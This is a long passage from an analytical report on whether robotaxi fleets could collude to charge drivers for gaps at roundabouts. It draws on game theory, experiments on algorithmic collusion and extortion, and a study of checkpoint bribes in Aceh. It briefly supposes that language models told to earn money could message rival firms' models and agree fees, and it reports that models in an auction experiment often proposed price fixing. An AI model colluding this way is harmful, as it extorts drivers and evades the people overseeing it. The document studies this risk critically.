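Several conditions in these experiments could also exist at a roundabout. The first is repeated interaction. On the 90-metre ring, a circling car passes 1,120 entries an hour. If the same cars stayed together, a driver was always waiting at each entry, and every pass counted as a round of learning, Klein's 500,000 rounds would take about 446 hours, or nearly 19 days, of continuous circling. The 20,000 rounds that PPO needed would take 18 hours. Cars that met for only an hour a day would need more than a year to complete Klein's rounds and 18 days to complete PPO's.

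The number of agents fits too. Three cars can close the 90-metre ring, and Calvano and colleagues found substantial collusion with three sellers.

Cars can also observe one another, but less completely than the simulated sellers, which always have access to the last price their rival charged. A car on the ring can detect that the one ahead has opened a gap, but not whether the driver paid 50 cents, 30 cents or nothing for it. Unless the cars publish their fees, a cartel member could undercut the others without being detected.

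Changing partners would be a bigger obstacle, because robotaxis that leave the roundabout whenever someone books a ride would keep meeting vehicles they hadn't learned alongside. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs with learning turned off. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried the same with learning on, and the sellers needed tens of thousands more rounds to recover part of the loss.

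Shared software could reduce that problem. If two companies' driving programs had trained against each other, any car from one company could work with any car from the other, even if the two cars had never met.

Safety rules would limit what a car can try in its driving more than in its pricing. A seller can test prices at random and lose only money, but a car can't close a gap at random while someone is pulling into it. It could still experiment with the fee and with safe spacings, such as 4.3 or 5.5 seconds.

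Cars may also not learn on the road. Klein notes that developers train self-driving software in simulation, and a company may keep the program fixed between updates. Cars with fixed programs could arrive at a roundabout already able to collude, but only if their training had included drivers who pay and other companies' cars. Somebody would have had to build that simulation, which makes an unplanned cartel less likely. Collusion could also develop more slowly through engineers' periodic updates, as described earlier, without such a simulation.

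The biggest difference between these experiments and the traffic simulations is the reward. Every seller in the experiments earns more when its customers pay more, whereas the simulated cars earned nothing from fees, so no amount of training would have taught them to charge one. A robotaxi company could add such a reward without changing the driving software, by telling a language model to earn money from idle cars and letting it message other companies' models. In the auction, a similar instruction and an open message channel were often enough to produce a proposal to fix prices. The models would probably have to agree on a fee in advance, because cars pass the entry about four seconds apart.

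## What keeps members from cheating or leaving

Each car in a three-car cartel has a reason to cheat. With the numbers assumed earlier, the cars together collect $200 an hour from drivers and each spends $30 an hour on circling, so an equal split leaves each with $36.67 an hour. A car that charged slightly less than the other two could take all the sales and keep about $170 an hour after costs. The others would keep circling until they noticed, which would help it keep the entry shut.

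*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains when sellers resist the temptation to cheat. Cheating must trigger retaliation that costs the cheater more than it gained, and the other sellers must find it worthwhile to retaliate.

### When holding out beats undercutting

Suppose the cars face the same choice every round. Let C be a member's profit in a round when everyone keeps to the agreed fee, D its profit in a round when it alone cheats, and N its profit in each round after the agreement collapses. The discount factor δ is the weight a member gives to profit in the next round relative to profit in the current one.

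A member that always keeps the agreement earns C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A cheater earns D once and N in every later round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

For the three cars, C is $36.67 and D is $170. N is zero, because the cars can park once there is no fee to collect. The discount factor must therefore be at least 133.33/170, or 0.78. The table repeats the calculation for larger cartels, assuming all members circle and the fees stay at $200.

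| Members | Each earns per hour | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $36.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | $20.00 | 0.88 |
| 5 | $10.00 | 0.94 |
| 6 | $3.33 | 0.98 |
| 7 | −$1.43 | No cartel is worth joining |

Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n sellers without such running costs, which would be 0.67 for three cars. The $30 cost of circling raises the threshold to 0.78 because it is a much bigger share of one car's third of the fees than of the whole $200.

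The $170 figure is probably too high, because a cheater serving all 600 drivers would have to open a gap on more than half of its passes. If the cheater could serve only 400, it would earn $103.33, and the threshold would fall to 0.65.

Harsher retaliation would also lower the threshold. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival. A car can escape a price war on the ring by parking, so the other members would have to punish it elsewhere, perhaps by refusing to yield to it around the city. If that cost the cheater $20 an hour, N would be −$20 and the threshold would be 0.70.

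A high enough discount factor makes a cartel possible but doesn't guarantee one. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't predict whether sellers will settle on a high price, or which price it would be.

### Cars that may not meet again

Interest hardly matters over such short periods. At 10% a year, waiting an hour for a dollar costs about a thousandth of a cent. The discount factor is therefore nearly equal to the chance that the same cars will still be together in the next round. A round lasts as long as the members take to notice cheating and react.

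Detecting cheating quickly can partly make up for short partnerships. Suppose each robotaxi waits 20 minutes on average for its next booking, and bookings arrive at random. The three cars then stay together for 6.7 minutes on average. For the group to have at least a 0.78 chance of staying together through a round, the others must react to cheating within about 1.6 minutes, or seven laps. If the three stayed together for an hour on average, they would have almost 15 minutes to react.

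*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) shows that cooperation is possible in theory even in a large population whose members meet at random and can't recognise one another. "Contagious" punishment can sustain it without requiring extreme patience. A player who meets a cheat starts cheating too, which turns later partners into cheats, until the breakdown spreads back to the player who started it. Under this scheme, a robotaxi undercut at one roundabout would undercut others at the next. In a large city, though, it might prefer to forgive the cheat, because spreading the breakdown would also destroy its own income from other coalitions.

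In experiments with people, Camera and Casari found that anonymous groups could sustain cooperation, and that some kinds of monitoring and punishment significantly increased it. Most participants punished selectively, so they didn't behave as the contagion theory assumes. Selective punishment would be easier for cars if they could recognise one another. Cameras can read number plates, but that helps only if a cheated car meets the cheat again.

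A shared record of past behaviour would remove this limit, because coalitions across the city could turn away a car that had cheated once. Suppose a robotaxi joins a different coalition for an hour each day and has a 99% chance of still being in service the next day. Its day-to-day discount factor is 0.99, even if it never sees the same partners twice. But somebody would have to keep the record and reject false complaints. The members would also need a reason to enforce it, since turning away a third car may mean earning nothing that day. Camera (2024) analyses a rule that combines punishment by the cheated partner with periodic punishment by the community. Compared with ending cooperation for good, this rule deters cheating less but gives people more reason to carry out the punishment.

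Common software could also keep the cartel together without repeated meetings. If all three cars run the same program, a change that makes one undercut makes the others undercut too. The developer then chooses between $36.67 a car and nothing, because no car can get the $170 by undercutting alone. This stops working if owners can adjust the fee themselves.

Individual cars may rarely meet twice, so the repeated contact that deters cheating would most plausibly come from fleet operators. Two or three companies could meet through their cars at hundreds of roundabouts every day, and a company that undercut the others at one roundabout would risk losing its fees at all of them. This risk deters undercutting only if each company's software counts losses across the whole fleet, because a car that learns only from its own earnings would not factor in losses to the company's other cars.

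### Can members see a secret discount?

The economist George Stigler saw policing a cartel as a problem of information, because any member that can break the agreement in secret will gain by it. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, starts with the chance p that a rival hears about a single price cut. If the cheater gives the discount to n customers, the chance that a rival hears about at least one is

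1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each secret discount has a 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that rivals hear of at least one is 63% with 100 customers and 99.996% with 1,000. Stigler concludes that secret discounts to many small customers rarely stay secret. But on the roundabout, the other members may find out too late. The short-lived trio can tolerate a delay of 1.6 minutes. A car selling to all 600 drivers an hour makes about 16 sales in that time, which gives the others only a 15% chance of hearing about the discounts.

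Sales are a better clue, because a discount is pointless unless it wins customers, and members can count the gaps that each car opens. But cheating is hard to tell from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to judging whether a die is fair. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but if the losses continue at that rate for enough rounds, they become convincing evidence that the die is unfair.

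If three honest cars are equally likely to make each sale and together make 60 sales in six minutes, each should make about 20. A given car would make 15 or fewer by chance about one time in nine. Over an hour, each should make about 200, and a given car would almost never make as few as 150 by chance. A 25% shortfall is therefore weak evidence of cheating after six minutes and strong evidence after an hour, but the cars may have left by then.

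Members can detect cheating sooner if they share information. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers have 100 customers, who normally stay with the same seller 90% of the time. A cheater could increase its sales by about 50% before any rival had grounds for suspicion, but by only 28.9% if the other nine pooled their records. On the ring, two honest cars could compare their counts, although neither could be certain that the other was honest.

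Stigler also expects collusion to be weaker when customers keep changing, because sellers can't tell when a regular customer has moved to a rival. Most drivers at a roundabout would have no regular seller, since they buy from whichever car comes next. He expects collusion to be stronger when customers report truthfully what they paid, so a public list of fees would help the cartel police its members. Large customers are the most likely to get secret discounts. One car's owner might make a private deal with a delivery company whose vans use the roundabout all day.

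A car could also give a discount without lowering its fee, by leaving a 7.6-second gap so that two drivers enter for one payment, or by offering credit towards a robotaxi ride. Drivers might invent cheaper offers, as Stigler says buyers often do, and so make the members suspicious of one another.

The cartel could remove much of the temptation to cheat by pooling all its fees in a common account and dividing them in fixed shares. A member that took sales from the others would then gain nothing, and members could detect withheld fees by looking for gaps without a matching payment. Stigler considers fixed shares probably the most efficient defence against secret discounts. The cartel could also assign customers to sellers, for instance by letting each car sell only at certain entries. Either method would leave evidence for investigators.

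### Dividing the fees

Unequal shares make cheating more likely, because the member with the smallest share gains the most from undercutting the others and loses the least if the cartel collapses. In the three-car example, a member that receives x dollars of the hourly fees will cooperate only if its discount factor is at least (200 − x)/170. If the factor is 0.8, each member must receive at least $64, which takes $192 of the $200. If it is 0.9, the minimum falls to $47 each, which leaves $59 that the members can divide unequally.

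A division must also discourage members from leaving together. *On the Stability of Collusion* (d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, 1986) defines the core as the set of divisions that no group could improve on by acting alone. The Shapley value, a common standard of fairness, isn't necessarily in the core. It pays each member the average amount it adds to the group's profit over every order in which the members could join.

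The table compares the two for cars A, B and C in three examples with assumed numbers. On a 60-metre ring, two cars are enough for one to pass each entry every 4.3 seconds. With the same fees and costs as before, two cars make a profit of $140 an hour and three make $110.

| Situation | Shapley value per hour | Divisions in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 90-metre ring, all three cars needed | $36.67 each | Any split of the $110 in which nobody loses money |
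| 60-metre ring, any two cars enough | $46.67 each | None |
| 60-metre ring, two cars enough but only A can take payments | A $93.33, B and C $23.33 each | A gets all $140 |

On the 90-metre ring, no smaller group can earn anything, so nobody has a better offer elsewhere.

On the 60-metre ring, two cars can earn the full $140 without a third. If all three share the money equally while one stays parked, A and B receive $93.33 between them and could have $140 by dropping C. C could then offer B a larger share to drop A, and no division of the money would end these offers. A spare member can therefore make a cartel less stable.

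The three cars could join in six orders. When only A can take payments, A completes a working pair in four of them, and B and C in one each, so A's Shapley value is four-sixths of $140. But if B and C received anything above their costs, A could replace one of them or demand a better deal from the other, so they would bid each other down until they only covered their costs.

### Free-riders and the size of the cartel

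A car could also stay in the cartel and collect its share of the fees without circling. With three members on the 90-metre ring, this can't last, because the entry opens as soon as one of them parks. With four members, one can park while the other three keep the entry closed. If all four split the fees equally, the parked car earns $50 an hour while the others earn $20 each. Taking turns would give everyone an average of $27.50, but only if the members check that each car does its share of the circling.

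Outsiders can free-ride as well. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a cartel that keeps its price high by selling less, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. Outsiders always earn more than members, but a member who leaves causes the price to fall, and this loss may outweigh the gain from becoming an outsider. The paper proves that a stable cartel size always exists when there are finitely many firms with identical costs.

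A stable cartel may achieve very little, however. In the paper's example, the only stable cartel has three members, no matter how many more firms there are. With ten firms, the example's formulas imply that a three-member cartel raises the price and its members' profits by just 2.3%, while outsiders' profits rise by 4.7%. A cartel of all ten would raise the price by a third, but it wouldn't last. Posada finds that outsiders need not benefit in this way when the firms' products differ.

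On a roundabout, losing one car can matter far more than losing one firm does in that example. The three-car cartel, the smallest that works, is internally stable because a member that leaves reopens the entry, so it loses $36.67 an hour and gains nothing. But a member that keeps circling and sells on its own account is still tempted to undercut.

Newcomers are a bigger threat to the three cars. With equal shares and every member circling, a fourth car would earn $20 an hour by joining, a fifth $10 and a sixth $3.33. If the cartel admitted them all, its total profit would fall from $110 an hour to $20, and the rest of the fees would be spent on circling. The members control the entries and would prefer to keep newcomers out, but a robotaxi could pay the 33-cent fee like any other driver and then stay on the ring. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that cheap entry undermines collusion because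 newcomers take part of the profit and members have less future profit to protect.

### Binding contracts

Members wouldn't have to rely on future meetings if they could sign binding contracts. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) simulates learning agents that can do this. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. The rule takes effect only if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game.

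In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5 units. The same fine would work for the two cars in the undercutting table near the start. A car that undercuts alone would keep 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 it earns by holding out. A car that holds out while the other undercuts would receive 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by undercutting too. Holding out is then always the better choice, even if the cars never meet again.

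Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when every agent can observe the full state of the game, and one agent proposes a contract from a wide enough range, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

The proof depends on the veto, because the other agents accept only if they do at least as well as they would without a contract. The proposer keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. It can reach that total with a contract that fines any departure from the best plan more than the departure could earn. In the undercutting game, the two cars earn 6 in total if both hold out, and each earns 1 without a contract. The proposer can charge the other car 2 for signing, which leaves the proposer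 with 5 and the other car with the same 1 it would earn without a contract.

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. Learning with contracts was difficult in the more complex games, so the researchers developed a two-stage method in which agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts and then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total in all three group sizes. In most of the complex games, the two-stage method did at least as well as a single program controlling every agent. One exception was a two-agent game of gathering apples, where the agents had so much space that they did best without contracts.

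One environment, Emergency Merge, resembles the roundabout. An ambulance approaches a merge behind a group of cars that can drive at only a quarter of its speed. For each moment of delay, the ambulance loses 100 units of reward and each car loses one. The cars have no selfish reason to let the ambulance pass, so it can offer to transfer reward to them according to how far behind it they are when it reaches the merge. Any car still in front transfers reward to the ambulance instead. Contracts significantly increased the total reward compared with agents that learned separately, with results similar to those of a single controller.

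The simulation is good evidence that contracts can help simulated vehicles make room for one another. However, it enforced the contracts automatically by changing the agents' rewards directly, so no agent could break one. On a real road, somebody would have to collect the fines, perhaps from deposits that the owners had paid in advance. The members would also still need to detect secret discounts before they could fine anyone for them.

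### When only some of those affected can sign

The theorem applies to the total reward of agents that can all veto the contract. If three cars sign a contract and the waiting drivers have no say, the contract maximises only the cars' total. With the assumed numbers, the drivers pay $200 an hour, of which the cars spend $90 on circling and keep $110. Together, the cars and drivers lose $90 an hour, plus the time the drivers spend waiting.

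Drivers would veto this contract if they could, because without it the cars would have no reason to circle and entry would be free. A contract among the cars alone can also make their threats more believable. Holding one non-payer at the front of the queue costs the cartel about 83 cents in delayed payments, so a member might prefer to let her in. If that member owed each of the other two a dollar for letting her in, it would do better to keep her waiting.

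Christoffersen and colleagues did not test contracts that leave out some of the affected agents. A simple test would let the cars in Emergency Merge sign with one another but not with the ambulance. The cars could then agree to block the ambulance until it paid almost as much as the delay would cost it. Even when all agents can sign, the theorem's guarantee fails if more than one of them can propose contracts, as any connected vehicle on a road could. An agent may then steer the game towards a worse situation to get a better deal when another agent proposes a contract.

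Payments can come from outside the group instead. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a principal, a separate party that learns which results to pay for and never charges the agents. They tested it in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins, and each agent earns five times as much from coins of its own colour. The principal tried to maximise the agents' total reward while paying as little as possible. For the same spending, its learned payments produced a much higher total than a simpler scheme inspired by Christoffersen and colleagues.

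A principal could also work for its own profit. Suppose an app company collects the $200 an hour in fees and pays the owners of the three cars $31 an hour each to keep them circling. The company keeps $107 an hour, and each owner earns a dollar an hour more than the car costs to run. As long as all payments go through the app, owners cannot undercut the fee, and the company only has to check that the cars keep circling.

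## How outsiders can refuse, avoid or compete

Even a cartel whose members stay together earns nothing unless drivers pay. A driver who receives an offer at the yield line can refuse it and wait, or pull out in front of a circling car. If she hears about the fee early enough, she can take another road. She can also complain to the authorities, but that won't shorten her wait at the roundabout. Other cars might sell her a gap for less or open one for free.

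### When the threat of a wait is credible

A threat is credible if carrying it out is still the coalition's best choice after the driver has refused to pay.

With the 33-cent fee assumed earlier, holding a driver who refuses to pay at the front of the queue for a minute delays about 83 cents in payments from the drivers behind her. If nobody else ever found out, the coalition would do better to let her in for free, and a driver who knew this would refuse to pay.

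The threat is easier to believe when nobody is waiting behind her. The cars are already circling to keep the other entries closed, so they lose nothing by making her wait. Even with a full queue, 83 cents is an upper estimate of their loss, because most of the drivers behind her will still pay when they reach the front.

Reputation can also make the threat credible. If the drivers behind her see her get in free, some of them will refuse too, and each refusal costs the coalition 33 cents. Blocking her is therefore worthwhile if it persuades at least three later drivers to pay. The coalition has good reason to block her if it expects to be at the same roundabout every morning, but not if its cars are about to leave for other bookings.

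In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) tested how much a visible record helps an extorter. One of the two players in their game could earn more than full cooperation paid by cooperating only part of the time, but often enough that cooperating was still the other player's best choice. Partners changed every round. When each new partner could see how often the player had cooperated in all earlier rounds, 10 of 29 players earned more than full cooperation paid. In a version where players fixed their strategies in advance, 17 of 29 did. When partners could see only the player's last action, none did.

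A cartel could build a similar record with an app that listed how long recent refusers had waited. The comparison is loose, though, because the players in the experiment withheld cooperation and didn't have to carry out a threat that would also hurt themselves.

### How people respond to extortion

Some drivers may refuse out of resentment, even when paying would leave them better off. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. Half faced a program designed to take the larger share of the gains, and half a generous one. In both cases, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but only 34.2% with the extortionate ones.

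Students who cooperated less with an extortionate program lost money, but the program lost more. Against the most extortionate program, cooperating 10% less cost a student 1.1 euro cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

A refusal at the roundabout could be similarly lopsided. If the fee is 17 cents and the threatened wait is a minute, a driver who refuses loses 33 cents' worth of time but saves the fee, so she is about 16 cents worse off. The coalition loses her 17 cents and is delayed in collecting about 42 cents from the drivers behind her. But the students faced the same opponent for 60 rounds, and a driver who uses the roundabout once a month has less reason to show that she will refuse.

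Refusing may not change an extorter's behaviour. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people often stopped cooperating with extorters, at their own expense, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. The extorters earned less than generous players unless they received a €10 bonus for outperforming their partner.

Extortion did pay in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where one player could replace a partner. Players with this power averaged 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 cents if they didn't. The extorters' partners averaged 16.1 cents. A cartel at a busy roundabout is closer to this case, because it can sell to drivers at the other three entries while one driver holds out.

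### A car that punishes drivers who push ahead

Blocking can also protect a cautious car from drivers who take advantage of it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, built an online game in which a person and a simulated self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer has the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

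For 18 participants, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision, so they could go first every time by driving at it. For the other 37, the car also backed off, but if a participant took the car's turn, the car blocked the bridge in the next round. It cooperated again once the participant had respected the right of way for a round.

Blocking the bridge costs the car time as well, so the researchers looked for the punishment that was cheapest for the car. They call this a Stackelberg punishment. Suppose the car follows strategy s and the person responds as well as possible. Write V_A(s) for the car's expected reward and V_B(s) for the person's. The car then chooses

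the s with the highest V_A(s) for which V_B(s) ≤ θ

where θ is a cap on the person's reward. With a cap of 2 cents, the car blocked the bridge for 18 seconds before crossing. The paper's thresholds imply that a person earned roughly 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second. Pushing ahead therefore gained about 2 cents, and the punishment cost at least 8.

About 15% of people in each group never pushed ahead. Among the rest, all 16 who faced a car that always backed off pushed ahead more than once, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced a car that punished them. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0016). The punishing car also honked while blocking people, which may explain part of the effect, although participants' survey answers suggest that the blocking mattered more.

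A cartel could use the same calculation to punish drivers who refuse to pay. One demonstration wouldn't convince everyone, though, because more than half of the people in the experiment pushed ahead again after being blocked. Worryingly, under this calculation, the car's best strategy without a cap is to cross first every time, even when the person has the right of way.

Templeton's *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* proposes a milder punishment for selfish human drivers. Automated cars would record their number plates, and after several selfish moves a fleet would stop making room for them until they promised to improve. Templeton thinks losing the goodwill of a single fleet would be enough to make a driver regret the selfish moves. A cartel could similarly keep a list of drivers who had refused to pay and deny them courtesy across the city.

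Other fleets could use the same method against the cartel by refusing to make room for its cars. Suppose each member earns $36.67 by circling for an hour a day and then carries passengers for ten hours. Circling would no longer be worthwhile if these refusals cost the member more than $3.67 in each of those ten hours. For a car whose time is worth $30 an hour, that is a delay of just over seven minutes per hour.

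### Taking turns without paying

In very heavy traffic, drivers on a roundabout sometimes let waiting drivers in for free. These free turns compete with paid gaps. Driving assistance might make them rarer, which would benefit a cartel.

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robotic cars over the internet. The two cars in each pair drove towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds. Players earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly. A player could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75%. Some pairs had automatic braking, and others had automatic steering that swerved both cars at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could send each other two preset messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you".

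The table shows the share of rounds in which one player gave way to the other, and the share in which this was part of a pattern of taking turns.

| Assistance | One player gave way, no messages | Players took turns, no messages | Players took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

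Without automatic steering, two cars that both keep going will crash, so one driver has to give way. Automatic steering prevents the crash, so a player does at least as well by driving straight on as by giving way, whatever the other player does. When both groups had messages, players with automatic steering earned 65 cents a round, compared with 56 for manual drivers. But they lost the habit of giving way. In another experiment, the researchers switched off automatic steering after five rounds, and players did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five.

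Each condition had only 15 pairs, and a head-on meeting differs from a yield line, where one side has priority. But if the result carries over to roundabouts, drivers whose cars handle close encounters for them may voluntarily let others go first less often.

### Pushing in

A driver can also pull out in front of a circling car and rely on it to brake. A car that is travelling at 7 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop in about 9.6 metres. The coalition's cars are 30 metres apart, so the driver has room to get in without a crash.

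If drivers learned that the cars always brake, they would start accepting shorter gaps. At a critical gap of 2 seconds, the coalition would need seven cars to close the 90-metre ring, and a coalition of that size would lose money under the fees and costs assumed earlier.

Human drivers may already accept smaller gaps when they move in front of automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars on highways and main roads. The median gap was 7.58 metres when human drivers moved in front of a Waymo car (706 lane changes) and 9.57 metres when they moved in front of another human driver (3,172 lane changes). The difference persisted at similar speeds.

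However, gaps of less than 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%. Alhuraish and colleagues can't tell whether drivers were exploiting the cars' caution or trusting them to brake smoothly. People's willingness to take advantage of machines varies between countries, as *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found in game experiments.

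Pushing in is safe only if the automated car yields. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. When Autoware.Universe had the right of way on a roundabout and another car pushed in, it reacted only once that car was in its path, which led to multiple crashes. In the roundabout tests in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), at least 73 runs ended in a collision. The automated car yielded in only 15 of the 120 runs without a collision.

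Waymo's cars seem to err toward too much caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. When a Waymo car had made a mistake, it had almost always been too cautious.

A cartel of cautious cars would probably lose control of the roundabout entry once local drivers got used to them. Cars that brake late could block the entry for longer, but only because pushing in front of them would be dangerous.

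### Taking another road

A driver won't pay more than her best alternative would cost her. If another road takes 25 seconds longer and she values her time at $20 an hour, the detour costs her $20 × 25/3600, or about 14 cents. The three-car coalition needs 15 cents from each of 600 drivers an hour to cover its hourly costs of $90, so it would narrowly lose money however long it threatened to keep drivers waiting.

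This depends on what the cars' time is worth. Three idle robotaxis that cost $5 an hour each would break even at 2.5 cents per driver and make a profit of about $68 an hour at 14 cents.

Whether drivers would pay to avoid the detour also depends on how much they value their time. A driver who values hers at $21.60 an hour or more would pay 15 cents. If only half of the drivers paid, the coalition would need 30 cents from each of them, and only drivers who value their time at $43.20 an hour or more would pay that.

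A detour protects drivers less from the fee if it gets congested. Suppose it takes 25 seconds longer when the other road is quiet, but 45 seconds longer once 200 drivers an hour have switched to it. The remaining 400 would then pay up to 25 cents each, which brings in $100 an hour and makes the coalition profitable again. Drivers also have to learn about the fee before they join the queue, because they can't leave a single-lane approach once cars have closed up behind them.

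### Rivals at one roundabout and coalitions in a row

If two coalitions have cars on the same roundabout, a driver has to pay only one of them to open a gap. If opening a gap costs a cent, each coalition gains by undercutting the other until the fee is close to a cent. Members of a single cartel are also tempted to undercut each other, but unlike rival coalitions, they have agreed not to. At a cent each, 600 drivers an hour would pay only $6 in total, so at least one coalition would have to leave or the two would have to agree on a higher fee.

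An outsider could also open gaps for others by circling slowly, because the cars behind can't overtake on a single-lane ring. Suppose a driver who has got in keeps going round at 5 metres per second. After about one lap, the three coalition cars have bunched up behind her. At intervals of 2.8 seconds, they take up 8.4 seconds of the 18-second lap, which leaves a 9.6-second gap in front of her, long enough for two waiting drivers to enter. Each slow lap costs her about 10 cents' worth of time and earns her nothing, but a city or a rival taxi company might be willing to pay for it.

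Competition has the opposite effect when the coalitions are at successive roundabouts. A driver who has to go through both roundabouts must pay both coalitions, so neither can win customers from the other by charging less.

In this example with assumed numbers, 600 cars an hour use a route when it is free, and none use it once the total charge reaches 60 cents. In between, the number falls in a straight line. If P is the total charge in dollars, the number of cars is

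q = 600 − 1,000P

A single coalition earns P × q, which is highest at a fee of 30 cents. With two coalitions, each sets its own fee and takes the other's as given. If the second charges p₂, the first earns p₁ × (600 − 1,000p₁ − 1,000p₂), which is highest when p₁ = 0.30 − p₂/2. The same holds for the second coalition, so both charge 20 cents.

| Coalitions in a row | Fee at each | Total charge | Cars per hour | Combined income per hour |
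|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 cents | 30 cents | 300 | $90.00 |
| 2 | 20 cents | 40 cents | 200 | $80.00 |
| 3 | 15 cents | 45 cents | 150 | $67.50 |
| 5 | 10 cents | 50 cents | 100 | $50.00 |

A coalition that raises its fee drives away the other coalitions' customers as well as its own, but it considers only its own loss. Two coalitions would earn more by merging and lowering the total charge to 30 cents, so drivers on such a route are better off with one large cartel than with several small ones.

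These incomes don't include the cost of circling. If circling costs $30 an hour per car, a single three-car coalition would break even, and two would lose a combined $100 an hour. If it costs $5, two coalitions would each make $25 an hour.

### Illegal payments on the roads to Aceh

Economists developed this model for chains of firms that each add their own charge, and later applied it to corruption. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* applies it to a builder who needs permits from several officials. *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) tests it on truck drivers who had to pay police and soldiers at successive checkpoints on the roads to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh.

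Between November 2005 and July 2006, surveyors rode along on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. Drivers typically offered 55 cents to $1.10 at a checkpoint. Illegal payments, including those at weigh stations and for protection, came to about $40 a trip, or 13% of the trip's cost. Officers charged more for newer trucks and more valuable cargo, so they were adjusting the price to what each driver could pay.

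After a peace agreement, the government withdrew more than 30,000 police and soldiers from Aceh. Trucks driving between Meulaboh and Medan had met 30.6 checkpoints per trip in Aceh, and after the withdrawal they met 2.5. They still met about 12 in North Sumatra, where no troops left. If the officers in North Sumatra ignored other checkpoints when setting their fees, those fees should have stayed the same. If one boss set the fees for the whole road, the fees in North Sumatra should have risen enough to keep the total per trip constant. If officers set their own fees but took other checkpoints into account, the increase should have been between these two.

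In North Sumatra, the average payment at a checkpoint rose by 0.55% to 0.79%, depending on the method, for each 1% fall in the number of checkpoints along the road. Olken and Barron calculate that removing 80% of checkpoints therefore reduced total checkpoint payments by only 51%.

The model predicts this for separate coalitions, but most of the estimates couldn't rule out a single boss. The two are hard to tell apart when there are many checkpoints. The number of checkpoints on the Meulaboh road fell from 42.5 to 15. For a fall of that size, the straight-line example predicts that the fee at each checkpoint rises by 0.96% for each 1% fall in the number of checkpoints, almost the same as the 1% expected from a single boss. A comparison of districts within Aceh gave better evidence that officers set their own fees.

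Fees on the Meulaboh road also rose by 16% between the start of a trip and the end, though the other road in the study, between Banda Aceh and Medan, showed no clear pattern. A driver near the destination has fewer payments left, so the next officer can take more of the trip's value. The second of two roundabout coalitions could likewise charge more than the first if it knew that the driver wasn't about to turn off.

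Most truck drivers paid without discussion. A driver who refused risked a chase, a beating, a long delay or a ticket that would cost several days of work. Payments were about 17% higher when an officer's gun was visible. The drivers also had no good detour. There was no other land route to Banda Aceh, and the alternative to the Meulaboh road had unpaved stretches that trucks could use only in the dry season. A roundabout cartel could threaten only delay, and most of those it charged would have another road. The study is therefore better evidence of how separate fee-takers respond to one another than of how much a cartel of cars could charge.

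Publicity may have helped the truck drivers. The researchers presented early results at a press conference in April 2006, and about two weeks later the number of checkpoints in Aceh began to fall, eventually by more than 25%. However, the police had also just raided one of the illegal checkpoints.

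## Law, monitoring and road design

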